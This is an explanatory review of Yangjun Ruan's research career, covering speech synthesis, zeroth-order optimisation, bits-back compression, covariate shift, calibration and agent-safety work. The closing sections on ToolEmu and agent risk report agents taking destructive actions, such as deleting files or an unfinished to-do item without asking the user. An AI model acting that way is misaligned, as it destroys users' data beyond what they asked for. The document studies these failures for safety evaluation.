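# Yangjun Ruan: research career from Zhejiang and Toronto to Stanford and industry

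## Education and first research, 2016 to 2020

Yangjun Ruan is a machine learning researcher whose papers range from speech synthesis and data compression to the abilities and risks of language models. Ruan's CV lists three papers as representative: ToolEmu (2023), on a method for finding risky behaviour in AI agents; a 2024 paper on observational scaling laws, which forecast what language models can do from the test scores of existing models; and BoLT (2025), on a method for learning more from limited text. As an undergraduate, Ruan worked on FastSpeech (2019), a speech synthesiser that Microsoft later put into a commercial product. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, has 15 entries under Ruan's name from 2019 to 2025, though three are workshop versions of papers that also appeared at a main conference.

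Nearly all of this work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, that turns an input such as a sentence or a picture into an output. Training means changing the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives the standard form of the task, which is to find the parameters that make one total as small as possible:

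$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $n$ for the number of examples, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's output on the input $x_i$ of example $i$, and $y_i$ for the right answer. $L$ penalizes the gap between output and answer, and the total, $\ell$, is the loss. The usual way to lower the loss is to compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and then move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

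A language model (LM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of that training and uses general text. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training that adapts the model to particular uses. An LM agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a command line, to act over several steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models.

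Ruan studied information engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou from September 2016 to June 2020. Their earliest paper, *Data Transmission in Mobile Edge Networks* (2019), was in communications engineering, written with Jinke Ren, who was joint first author, and Guanding Yu. It works out how much to compress data in a mobile network, and where to compress it, to minimize the total delay.

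From February to June 2019, Ruan was a research assistant under Zhou Zhao of Zhejiang and Tao Qin of Microsoft Research. FastSpeech resulted from this work. From July to September 2019, Ruan worked with Cho-Jui Hsieh at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), through an exchange programme called Cross-disciplinary Scholars in Science and Technology. Ruan's last post before graduation was an internship with Li Dong and Furu Wei at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, from November 2019 to June 2020. Ruan worked there on the Transformer (the network design behind most current language models) and implicit deep learning, in which a network's output is the solution of an equation rather than the result of a fixed stack of layers. Ruan's CV lists no paper with Dong or Wei. In July 2020 Ruan started research at the University of Toronto, and began a PhD there that September.

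### FastSpeech

Most neural text-to-speech systems of the late 2010s worked in two stages. One network turned the text into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. A second program, the vocoder, turned the chart into audio. Yi Ren, Ruan and colleagues set out to speed up the first stage in *FastSpeech* (2019). Ren and Ruan were joint first authors, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

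A spectrogram is a sequence of frames. With the paper's settings, each frame is 80 numbers and advances the speech by about 12 milliseconds, so a sentence of six or seven seconds takes around 560 frames. The leading systems, such as Tacotron 2 and Transformer TTS, were autoregressive, meaning the network generated one frame at a time and used each as input for the next. A graphics chip can do thousands of calculations at once, but that was little help because the network couldn't start a frame until it had finished the previous one. Mistakes also carried forward from frame to frame. At every frame, the network also had to work out again which part of the text it had reached, using a mechanism called attention. When this went wrong, the voice skipped or repeated words.

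Producing all the frames at once is difficult because the input is a sequence of phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech, and there are far fewer phonemes than frames. An autoregressive network determines the timing as it generates the frames, but a parallel network needs the timing in advance.

FastSpeech uses a small extra network, the duration predictor, to estimate how many frames each phoneme will last. The first half of the main network turns the phonemes into internal vectors, say $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$. A component called the length regulator then repeats each vector for its predicted number of frames. If the predicted durations are 2, 2, 3 and 1, it produces two copies of $h_1$, two of $h_2$, three of $h_3$ and one of $h_4$. The second half of the network computes all eight frames together from these eight vectors. Scaling the durations changes the speed of the voice. Multiplying them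 by 1.3 and rounding gives 3, 3, 4 and 1, which slows the speech, while multiplying by 0.5 speeds it up. Lengthening the space between two words adds a pause.

The duration predictor needs examples to learn from, and recordings do not come with a label for how long each phoneme lasts. Ren and Ruan's team took the labels from an ordinary autoregressive model, which they trained first and called the teacher. A Transformer has several attention mechanisms ("heads") side by side, and only some of them track the text in order. To choose one, the team scored each head by

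$$F = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \max_{t}\, a_{s,t}$$

where $S$ is the number of frames and $a_{s,t}$ is the weight that frame $s$ gives to phoneme $t$. They kept the head with the highest $F$ and counted, for each phoneme, the frames that gave it the most weight. One of the reviewers, in the reports that NeurIPS (2019) published, objected that $F$ measures how confident a head is and not whether it moves through the text in order. That is right as far as the formula goes: a head that put all its weight on the opening phoneme throughout would get a perfect score. In practice the choice evidently worked well enough to train on.

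The team also trained FastSpeech to reproduce the teacher model's spectrograms instead of those of the human recordings. A person can read the same sentence in many ways, but the teacher's output varies less, which makes it easier to imitate. When the team left this step out, listeners rated FastSpeech's speech 0.325 points lower in side-by-side comparison.

The headline figure of the paper is a 270-fold speed-up. It refers to the spectrogram alone:

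| Average time per sentence | Transformer TTS | FastSpeech | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram only | 6.735 s | 0.025 s | 269.4 times |
| Finished audio | 6.895 s | 0.180 s | 38.3 times |

FastSpeech generates spectrograms 270 times faster, cutting that stage from nearly seven seconds to 0.025. The vocoder still adds about 0.16 seconds, so the listener gets speech 38 times faster overall. The comparison is with an autoregressive model of almost the same size (30.7 million parameters against 30.1 million), processing one sentence at a time on one Nvidia V100 graphics chip. The 270-fold ratio would be larger for longer sentences, because the autoregressive model's time grows with sentence length while FastSpeech's barely changes. A reviewer found the latencies "unrealistically fast" and hard to reconcile with the paper's own graph, and asked how many sentences the team had processed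 at once. In the published version, the team specified one.

FastSpeech's speed came with very little loss of quality, by the paper's main measure. At least 20 native English speakers rated each clip on a five-point scale. FastSpeech averaged 3.84 and the autoregressive Transformer 3.88, with margins of error of nearly 0.1. Real recordings scored 4.41, but only 4.00 after being converted to spectrograms and back to audio with the vocoder, so the vocoder reduced quality more than either model did. The team also tested 50 sentences that are hard for speech systems, including strings of digits and file paths read out letter by letter. The Transformer skipped or repeated words in 17 of them, Tacotron 2 in 12 and FastSpeech in none. One reviewer objected to the word "controllable" in the paper's title, writing that in speech research it means control over pitch and expression, and that adjusting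 speed and pauses is trivial.

Another reviewer had asked why FastSpeech should learn from the teacher's spectrograms at all, when the real ones hold more accurate information. Within a year, Yi Ren and a partly new team that did not include Ruan had come to agree. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2020) write in *FastSpeech 2* that the original's two-stage training is slow and complicated, the teacher's spectrograms have lost detail, and the durations taken from its attention are not accurate enough. They dropped the teacher, trained on real recordings, and took the durations from a separate alignment tool. They kept the length regulator and the duration predictor, and added predictors for pitch and loudness. Training became three times faster.

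Listening tests in the *FastSpeech 2* paper also made the original's quality look worse. On the five-point scale, FastSpeech still came close to the autoregressive Transformer, 3.68 against 3.72. But when listeners compared clips directly with FastSpeech 2, they rated the Transformer 0.235 points lower and the original FastSpeech 0.885 lower. Direct comparisons can reveal small differences that separate ratings miss, but this gap was not small. Microsoft's *FastSpeech* article had reported that the system always matched its teacher model on further voices and languages, so the size of the loss in quality may depend on the data.

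Microsoft did use the method in its Azure cloud service. Zhao, Ding and colleagues, writing for Azure, describe a teacher model trained on more than 3,000 hours of speech in over 50 languages and regional variants. They adapt the teacher to a new speaker with about two hours of that person's voice, use it to generate training material, and train a FastSpeech "student" that customers then use. The student makes spectrograms ten times faster than Azure's earlier production systems. That is far less than 270 times, but the hardware and the system it replaced were both different, and for a company paying for servers the comparison with its own previous system is probably the one that matters. A later Azure model, Uni-TTSv4, still stretched the text by predicted durations, using a component that Microsoft's *Azure AI milestone* traces to FastSpeech 2. Azure has since moved to a newer generation,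 Dragon HD Omni, which He (2026) presents as a single model with over 700 voices.

Elsewhere, the field has partly returned to generating speech one step at a time. *DLLM-TTS* (2026) describes a dominant approach in which a system converts sound into discrete tokens and then predicts the next token, as a language model does. VALL-E, which pioneered this approach, was trained on 60,000 hours of speech and can imitate a voice from a three-second sample. FastSpeech was trained on 24 hours of recordings and could not copy a new voice. Generating speech step by step also brought back the old delay, which parallel systems are again being used to reduce. According to the *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the best of these parallel systems offer competitive quality.

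Timing is still a problem in both kinds of system. Many parallel systems still rely on durations predicted phoneme by phoneme or on some other explicit alignment, as *MAGIC-TTS* (2026) notes, while most large systems learn timing implicitly and give the user no control over it. *MAGIC-TTS* restores that control with explicit durations and pauses. Other designs replace the single predicted duration. *Adaptive Duration Model for Text Speech Alignment* (2025) cites some that sample a whole sequence of durations from a learned distribution and others that assume a fixed ratio between text length and speech length.

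### Optimising without gradients

Ruan's summer at UCLA led to a first-author paper on a quite different problem. *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (2019), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020, deals with optimisation when no gradient is available. A zeroth-order oracle returns only the value of a function at a given input. Ruan's co-authors were Hsieh, Yuanhao Xiong of UCLA, and Sashank Reddi and Sanjiv Kumar of Google.

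A standard case is the black-box attack on an image classifier. The attacker can submit pictures and read the scores that come back, but cannot look inside the program. The aim is a change to the picture, too slight for a person to care about, that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. The unknowns $\theta$ are now the changes to the pixels, and the function $f$ measures how far the attack is from success. Without access to the network the attacker has to estimate the gradient by trial:

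$$\hat{\nabla} f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(\theta + \mu u_i) - f(\theta)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction, $\mu$ is a small step and $q$ is the number of directions. You nudge the picture a little in each direction, see how much $f$ changes, and average the directions, weighted by those changes. The result is noisy, because even a small colour image from CIFAR-10, a common test collection, consists of 3,072 numbers, and 50 random directions explore very little of a space that size. In their slides on the method, Ruan, Xiong and colleagues say that a zeroth-order method usually takes about $d$ times as long as the same method with true gradients, where $d$ is the number of unknowns.

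Hand-designed algorithms feed this noisy estimate into a fixed rule. Ruan and the others built on "learning to learn", which replaces the rule with a neural network trained on sample problems and had until then relied on real gradients. Their optimiser consists of two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. UpdateRNN takes the estimated gradient and outputs the change to make to $\theta$, and its memory lets it draw on earlier steps when the current estimate is poor. QueryRNN takes the last estimate and the last change and outputs a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which sets how the random directions spread out. The optimiser thus concentrates its queries on the parts of the space that have mattered so far instead of sampling evenly in all directions.

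Training such an optimiser is difficult because the training signal has to pass through a random draw and then through a function whose gradient is not available. The team handled the draw with a standard trick. They sampled plain noise $z$ and set $u = \Sigma^{1/2} z$, so that $u$ depends smoothly on $\Sigma$. They could measure the function's slope along each coordinate separately, which takes two function values per coordinate. With 3,072 coordinates that is a lot of computation, but it is needed only during training, not each time the optimiser is used.

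The main test was the black-box attack, on 100 test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 100 from CIFAR-10. The optimisers used 20 or 50 random directions at each step, and the team ran each attack ten times per image. The learned optimiser reduced the loss faster than the hand-designed algorithms and reached a lower final value. The team also tested the two networks separately and found that each contributed to the improvement and that QueryRNN made the gradient estimates more accurate. The result holds for problems that resemble the training problems. A learned optimiser is not guaranteed to work on a very different function, where a hand-designed one behaves more predictably.

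Later researchers have built on both the learned sampling and the learned optimiser. *Learning Sampling Policy to Achieve Fewer Queries for Zeroth-Order Optimization* proposes learning a sampling policy in place of the existing approach, used by QueryRNN, of learning a distribution for the random directions. *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) applies a learned optimiser to fine-tuning language models, where avoiding gradients can save a lot of memory.

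## Compression and robust representations at Toronto, 2020 to 2022

Ruan's PhD at Toronto was in computer science, with an affiliation to the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the city. Ruan's advisers were Chris Maddison and Jimmy Ba, though Ba first appears as a co-author on the 2023 language model papers. For July 2020 to March 2022, Ruan's CV lists only Maddison as adviser and the topics as representation learning, distribution shift and neural compression. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input for later use, and a distribution shift is a change in the data between training and use.

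According to Maddison's CV, the Toronto faculty post began in 2020, the year Maddison finished a doctorate at Oxford under Arnaud Doucet and Yee Whye Teh. Maddison had also been a founding member of AlphaGo, the DeepMind project whose program beat a world champion at Go. Much of Maddison's research concerned variational inference, which replaces a probability that is too hard to compute with a bound that is easier to compute, and Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity from random samples. Maddison's publications include *Filtering Variational Objectives* (2017) and *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (2018), both on bounds of the kind that Ruan's first Toronto paper turned into a compressor.

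### Bits-back coding

A lossless compressor shrinks a file so that the receiver can rebuild it exactly. Any model that assigns probabilities to data can be the basis for one. A standard program called an entropy coder uses about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits to encode data $x$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives $x$, so likely data get short codes and a better model produces smaller files.

A latent variable model assumes that an unobserved quantity $z$ helps generate the data $x$. For a scanned digit, $z$ might capture which digit it is and how far it slants. The model consists of a prior $p(z)$ and a likelihood $p(x \mid z)$, and the probability of $x$ is the sum of $p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$ over every possible $z$. For realistic models, that sum has too many terms to compute. The sender could instead pick one $z$, send it, and then send $x$ given $z$. This wastes bits because several values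 of $z$ usually fit the same $x$, and the sender uses bits to specify one of them when the receiver only needs $x$.

Bits-back coding recovers the waste by making the choice of $z$ carry other information. The sender usually has more to transmit, such as a batch of images already compressed into a string of bits. *Proteus* (2026), a paper on compressing laser scans, gives the standard procedure in three steps:

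1. Take bits off the existing message and use them to pick $z$ from $q(z \mid x)$, a neural network's guess at which values of $z$ fit $x$. (An entropy coder run backwards does this.) The message gets shorter by $-\log_2 q(z \mid x)$ bits.
2. Encode $x$ using $p(x \mid z)$, which adds $-\log_2 p(x \mid z)$ bits.
3. Encode $z$ using $p(z)$, which adds $-\log_2 p(z)$ bits.

The receiver works in reverse, reading $z$ and then $x$. Knowing $x$, the receiver can compute the same $q$ and work out which bits must have led the sender to that $z$. Those bits have travelled free. The net cost of $x$ is therefore

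$$-\log_2 p(x \mid z) - \log_2 p(z) + \log_2 q(z \mid x) = -\log_2 \frac{p(x, z)}{q(z \mid x)}$$

Averaged over the draw of $z$, this is the negative of the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(x, z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] \le \log_2 p(x)$$

The ELBO is a computable lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data, so the average code length can't fall below the ideal $-\log_2 p(x)$. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the guess $q$ is from the true distribution of $z$ given $x$.

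Suppose $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the data $x$ to be sent have probability 0.8 if $z = 0$ and 0.2 if $z = 1$. Then $p(x) = 0.5$ and the ideal code length is 1 bit. If the guess $q$ is 50/50, the sender gets 1 bit back by choosing $z$ and uses 1 bit to send it. The net length is then the number of bits needed for $x$ itself, which is 0.32 if $z$ is 0 and 2.32 if $z$ is 1, or 1.32 on average. With the right guess, 80/20, the net length would be exactly 1 bit either way.

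In *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (2021), Ruan and joint first authors Karen Ullrich and Daniel Severo found a way to narrow this gap without a better guess. Their co-authors included Maddison, Doucet and James Townsend, whose 2019 work had made bits-back coding practical for neural networks. The sender now draws $N$ candidates $z_1, \dots, z_N$ from $q$ and gives each an importance weight, $w_i = p(x, z_i)/q(z_i \mid x)$. The weight is high when the model finds a candidate plausible and $q$ underrated it. The sender picks one candidate with probability proportional to its weight, once more using bits from the message, and encodes $x$ with that one. The unused candidates and the position of the chosen one also go into the message, so that the receiver can undo every choice. Most of the terms cancel, and the net cost is

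$$-\log_2\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\right)$$

The average net code length is the negative of the importance-weighted bound, a tighter version of the ELBO. With $N = 1$, it is the ordinary bits-back code length.

In the example the weights are 0.8 for $z = 0$ and 0.2 for $z = 1$. Two draws are both 0 a quarter of the time, which gives an average weight of 0.8 and a code length of 0.32 bits. They are both 1 another quarter of the time, which gives 0.2 and 2.32 bits, and they differ the other half, which gives 0.5 and 1 bit. The expected code length is therefore 1.16 bits. Four draws reduce it to 1.07 bits. With more draws it approaches 1 bit but never falls below it, because extra samples compensate for a poor guess at $z$ but not for a poor model of the data.

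Drawing more candidates takes more bits from the message, and at the start there may be no message to take them from, so the sender has to supply filler, known as initial bits. The team reduced the number of initial bits needed by coupling the candidates, which means deriving them from shared random bits instead of drawing each one separately. In the team's tests, the method compressed better than ordinary bits-back coding, especially on sequences and on data unlike the training set. A network's guess at $z$ is likely to be worst on unfamiliar data, which leaves the method more room to improve compression. Ruan presented the work as a long talk at the ICML conference in June 2021.

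Later compressors have gained more from better models than from better coding. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) compresses CIFAR-10 images to 2.37 bits per colour value, against 2.71 for the best earlier system it lists, by using the ordinary bits-back coder with a stronger model. Bits-back coding has also spread to new kinds of data. The order of items in a set carries no information, so a coder can treat it as the latent variable and save the bits it would otherwise use. *Lossless Compression of Vector IDs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) uses this to shrink search indexes, and *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes a related method, shuffle coding, as the state of the art for unordered data. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) cites savings of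 up to 5–7% on the stored weights of large language models. The need for initial bits is still a drawback, and *Proteus* gives it as the reason that bits-back coding suits whole datasets and not single images. Ruan used the importance-weighted bound again in 2025 in BoLT, where the latent variable is the reasoning behind a text.

### Representations under covariate shift

A classifier trained on photographs often fails on sketches, even though the correct label for a sketch of a dog is still "dog". This is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change between training and use but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) worked out what a representation needs for a predictor trained in one domain (the source) to be reliable in another (the target). Ruan and Yann Dubois were joint first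 authors.

In their set-up, one person trains an encoder that turns each input $X$ into a representation $Z$. Someone else then trains a predictor on $Z$ with labels from the source domain only. To isolate the effect of the shift, the theory gives this second person unlimited source data. Several predictors may be equally good on the source, and the score of the representation is the error, on the target, of the worst of them. Ruan and colleagues assumed that the best answer to a given input is the same in every domain and that every answer occurs in every domain. They then proved that a representation is optimal if and only if

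- some single predictor can reach the lowest possible error from $Z$ in all domains at once, and
- $Z$ takes the same set of values (its "support") in every domain.

For example, a predictor might be trained on photos of cats and dogs and then used on sketches. If the encoder gives sketches values of $Z$ that no photo has, the predictor has learned nothing about those values and may give any answer. If the encoder gives dog sketches the same values as cat photos, the predictor will be wrong. The theorem requires less than many earlier methods, which tried to match the whole distribution of $Z$, including how often each value occurs. That can be impossible. If dogs make up half the photos but nine tenths of the sketches, no representation that separates dogs from cats can have the same frequencies in both.

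Nobody can meet these conditions without knowing something about the target domain. Ruan and colleagues proved that if you choose an encoder from the source domain alone, then for every new domain where it helps, there are many where it is strictly worse than a constant representation, which is the same for every input. For example, you can't tell from photos alone whether an encoder will confuse cats and dogs in pencil drawings. They tested this on PACS, a collection of images in four styles. The worst-case predictor had a log-likelihood of −0.8 (zero is perfect) when the encoder's training included the target style, and −4.2 when it didn't. The result may also explain why none of the specialised methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared on the DomainBed benchmark reliably beat ordinary training.

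Labels from every domain are rarely available, so Ruan and colleagues derived a self-supervised version, which needs none. It uses augmentations, altered versions $A$ of each input that keep the information relevant to the task. The encoder minimizes

$$-I[A; Z] + \lambda\, B[Z, D]$$

where $I[A;Z]$ is the mutual information, or how much $Z$ reveals about $A$. Training estimates it by contrastive learning, in which the network has to pick out an input's own augmentation from among those of other inputs. The penalty $B$, with weight $\lambda$, pushes the representations of different domains $D$ onto the same values. One form of it, CAD, reduces what $Z$ reveals about the domain. Another needs no domain labels and charges for the number of bits it would take to encode $Z$, using a bound borrowed from neural compression.

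The objective works only if the augmentations do not preserve the image's domain. Cropping a photo or changing its colours gives another photo, so these augmentations do not teach the network to place photos near sketches. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" can describe either. CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and Ruan and colleagues proposed that the captions are why it performs so well on unfamiliar kinds of image. On PACS, with the CAD penalty, ordinary crops and colour changes gave 61.7% accuracy on new styles, while pairing images of the same class across styles gave 96.7%. Allowing cross-style pairs only a tenth of the time still gave 96.6%.

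The main test took existing CLIP models, added a small trainable network on top, and trained that with the CAD penalty. These are the accuracies (in %) on four of the five DomainBed collections:

| Model | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier DomainBed result | 87.2 | 68.4 | 54.4 | 41.8 |
| DINO + CAD | 76.1 | 56.9 | 25.9 | 33.6 |
| Small CLIP | 90.3 | 70.6 | 29.6 | 47.7 |
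| Small CLIP + CAD | 92.0 | 71.9 | 36.2 | 48.8 |
| Large CLIP | 93.7 | 79.6 | 36.9 | 52.8 |
| Large CLIP + CAD | 94.9 | 80.0 | 40.6 | 53.7 |

Most of the improvement came from CLIP itself, and the penalty usually added a point or two. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, the penalty did not help the small model, which scored 36.4% after the same extra training without it. CLIP also did far worse there than older methods, probably because its training data had few such pictures. The authors also trained extra layers on 400 million public image–caption pairs. The compression penalty raised average accuracy on seven shifted test sets from 50.0% to 51.3%, but unmodified CLIP scored 52.6%. They attributed the shortfall to lower-quality data and to training only the added layers.

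The comparison with DINO, a self-supervised model that uses ordinary augmentations, was meant to support the claim that captions explain CLIP's robustness. But DINO had also learned from a much narrower set of images, so the two models differed in both training method and data. Four months later, experiments in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separated these factors. They ruled out the size of the training set, the captions and the contrastive loss as the main cause, which left the choice of training images. By 2024 this was the usual view. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) credits diverse training data, and adds that CLIP stays robust even after researchers remove the training images that most resemble the test. So the captions now look more like a convenient way to collect varied data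 than the source of the robustness. The theorem doesn't depend on whether captions are the source. It requires some knowledge of the target, which fits the later findings quite well, though it describes an ideal case with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictor.

### Logic problems and a summer at Google

*Augment with Care* (Duan, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2022), on which Ruan was the fourth of five authors, also used contrastive learning. It addressed Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. Labelling a formula requires solving this problem, which can take a lot of computation, so the team trained a network on unlabelled formulas. They compared two kinds of augmentation. General-purpose methods for graphs delete or rewire parts at random, which can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.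 The other kind used transformations from SAT solvers that never change whether a formula is satisfiable. Resolution, for instance, takes "$x$ or $a$" and "not $x$ or $b$" and adds "$a$ or $b$", which follows from them.

On four types of formula, the best answer-preserving pairs of augmentations gave accuracies of 86% to 97%, compared with 54% to 70% for the best random pairs. With 100 labels, the network matched or beat the best conventionally trained one with 10,000. Resolution worked well only when the team also deleted clauses that had become redundant. Otherwise both versions still contained the original formula, and the network could match them without learning any logic. The formulas in these comparisons had at most 40 variables, so the result is about learning from few labels, not solving hard problems.

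From June to September 2022, Ruan was a student researcher at Google, working with Ian Fischer and Joshua Dillon on ensembles, which combine several models. Training many large encoders takes a lot of compute, so in *Weighted Ensemble Self-Supervised Learning*, Ruan, Singh and colleagues (2022) copied only the projection head, a small network on top of the encoder that sorts images into soft clusters and is discarded after training. In DINO, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher", a running average of earlier versions of the student, and both produce their output through a projection head. Ruan and colleagues gave one encoder up to 16 heads, each with its own clusters.

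The gain from using more heads depended on how they combined them. They tested the encoder on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, using one labelled picture per class. One head gave 40.6% accuracy. Averaging the losses of 16 heads gave 40.4%, because the heads all learned much the same clusters. Averaging their predictions before computing the loss gave 41.9%. The best method weighted each head by its teacher's confidence on each image, which led the heads to specialise and gave 44.0%. In a separate timing test on a larger encoder, using 16 heads lengthened training from 5.8 hours to 6.3.

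Careful tuning improved scores at least as much as the ensemble did, though. The published DINO model of the same size, which was trained for longer, scored 38.9% on the one-picture test. Retuning it, mainly by shrinking the head, raised the score to 44.6%, and the ensemble added another 3 points. With all the labels available, the ensemble added about one point. The paper reported new records for learning from few labels, but on the largest encoder, the earlier MSN model, trained for twice as long, remained ahead with two or five pictures per class. DINO's basic method is still in use. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, studies a later version of the same student–teacher loss.

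## The turn to language models and the risks of agents, 2022 to 2025

After the summer at Google, Ruan's research shifted to language models, agents and evaluation. Ruan's CV dates this work at Toronto from October 2022 and lists Jimmy Ba as an adviser alongside Maddison from then on. In November 2023 Ruan also became a visiting student researcher at Stanford, advised by Tatsunori Hashimoto, and worked on scaling laws, synthetic data, pretraining and agents. Ruan's PhD research at Toronto continued during the visit.

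Much of the new work dealt with how far people can rely on language models, first to answer questions and then to act as agents.

### Calibration and uncertainty

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Language models are often overconfident, particularly after fine-tuning to follow instructions. Ensembles are a known remedy for overconfidence in neural networks, but training and running several large language models is expensive. *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2023, proposed a cheaper substitute called CAPE. Mingjian Jiang and Ruan were joint first authors, and Ba was the last author.

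CAPE uses one model and varies the prompt, for example by rewording the template or changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Such changes shouldn't affect the answer but often do, so the varied prompts can serve as the members of an ensemble. The method needs no training, and the model can process all the prompts in one batch. Jiang and colleagues reported significantly better calibration for instruction-tuned models.

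A single confidence score is less useful for a long answer that mixes true and false statements. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, scored each claim separately. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS, and Hashimoto was its last author. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question five or ten times.
2. Have the model split some of these answers into single claims and merge those that mean the same.
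3. Have it decide which answers support which claims, and draw a link for each match. The result is a graph with answers on one side and claims on the other.
4. Score each claim by its position in the graph.

An earlier method, self-consistency, takes the share of answers that support a claim, which amounts to counting the claim's links. Jiang and colleagues compared this with several other measures of a node's importance and found that closeness centrality worked best. For a connected graph it is

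$$C(v) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)}$$

where $V$ is the set of all answers and claims, and $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $v$ to $u$.

Suppose the first of three answers supports claims A, B and C, the second supports A and B, and the third supports A and D. Self-consistency gives C and D the same score because each appears in one answer. But the answer containing C shares two claims with another answer, while the one containing D shares only A with the others. The distances to the other six nodes add up to 15 from C and 17 from D, so C scores 6/15, or 0.40, and D scores 6/17, or 0.35.

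The main tests used questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4-Turbo checked each claim against the page. One measure was the chance that a true claim scores higher than a false one. On the FActScore dataset, with five answers from GPT-3.5, this was 75% when the model stated its confidence in each claim, 84% with self-consistency and 89% with closeness. With ten answers from GPT-4, the figures were 70%, 84% and 86%, so the graph added less there. The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 6.8%, is for a different measure that focuses on catching false claims.

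Jiang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers, by dropping claims that scored below a threshold and having the model combine the rest into one text. The resulting answers were 2–4% more factual than those from the best earlier method. At the setting where 95% of claims were true, the answers contained 70% more true claims. However, the repeated sampling and checking takes extra computation, and the method assumes that each claim makes sense by itself. Because the scores measure agreement, a falsehood that the model repeats in every answer will still get a high score.

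### ToolEmu

ToolEmu is a method for finding risky actions by language model agents, such as deleting a file or sending an email, before those actions do damage. Filtering out doubtful claims cannot undo them. Ruan and Honghua Dong shared first authorship of the paper, *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, which was a spotlight at ICLR in 2024.

Testing an agent on real accounts could cause the harm that the test is meant to find, and building a safe copy of every tool takes a lot of work. ToolEmu instead uses a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to search a mailbox or run a command, this model writes a plausible result, and the agent continues from there. Another language model then reads the transcript and rates the agent's safety by how likely and how severe the possible harm is. A similar evaluator rates how helpful the agent was. The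 test collection has 144 cases with 311 simulated tools and covers nine kinds of risk, including privacy breaches and financial loss.

The paper's co-authors included Ruan's advisers at both universities, Maddison and Ba at Toronto and Hashimoto at Stanford. Hashimoto was already a co-author when it first appeared in September 2023, before Ruan's visit began. Yann Dubois, joint first author of the covariate shift paper, was also a co-author. Ruan presented ToolEmu at the Toronto Data Workshop in October 2023, at Google Research in November, at the Vector Institute's AI safety seminar in December and at the AI TIME forum in January 2024.

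Other researchers have since used the test cases to study remedies. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) ran 12 models on the 144 cases to test whether agents are safer when they can quit a task. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access. The request is ambiguous, and an agent that cannot quit may give access to the wrong person.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

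Ruan's own follow-up, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined why agents take such risks. A language model will answer yes when asked whether a command that wipes a hard disk is dangerous, but the same model may run a dangerous command as an agent. The paper measured this difference. Yuzhi Tang and Tianxiao Li were joint first authors, and Ruan and Dong shared the senior role.

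They first ran several agents on the ToolEmu cases, which produced 934 transcripts. An automatic evaluator found risky actions in 524 of these. After removing near-duplicates and checking the rest by hand, the team had 328 transcripts, and made three tests from each:

- For the knowledge test, a language model reduces the transcript to a short description, such as a user with a nearly full disk who wants to free up space and an agent that deletes files without checking whether they matter. The model under test has to say whether this is risky.
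- For the identification test, the model reads the full transcript, with every tool call and result, and answers the same question.
- For the execution test, the model is the agent. It starts from the transcript cut off just before the risky action, and continues the task. It passes only if the safety evaluator gives the full 3 points out of 3.

On average, the nine models passed 99.3% of the knowledge tests, 78.2% of the identification tests and 13.3% of the execution tests, which measured whether they avoided the risk. In one failure, a user asked Claude 3 Opus to remove all to-do items with "Test" in the title. It deleted an unfinished item about studying for a maths exam without asking whether the user meant that one.

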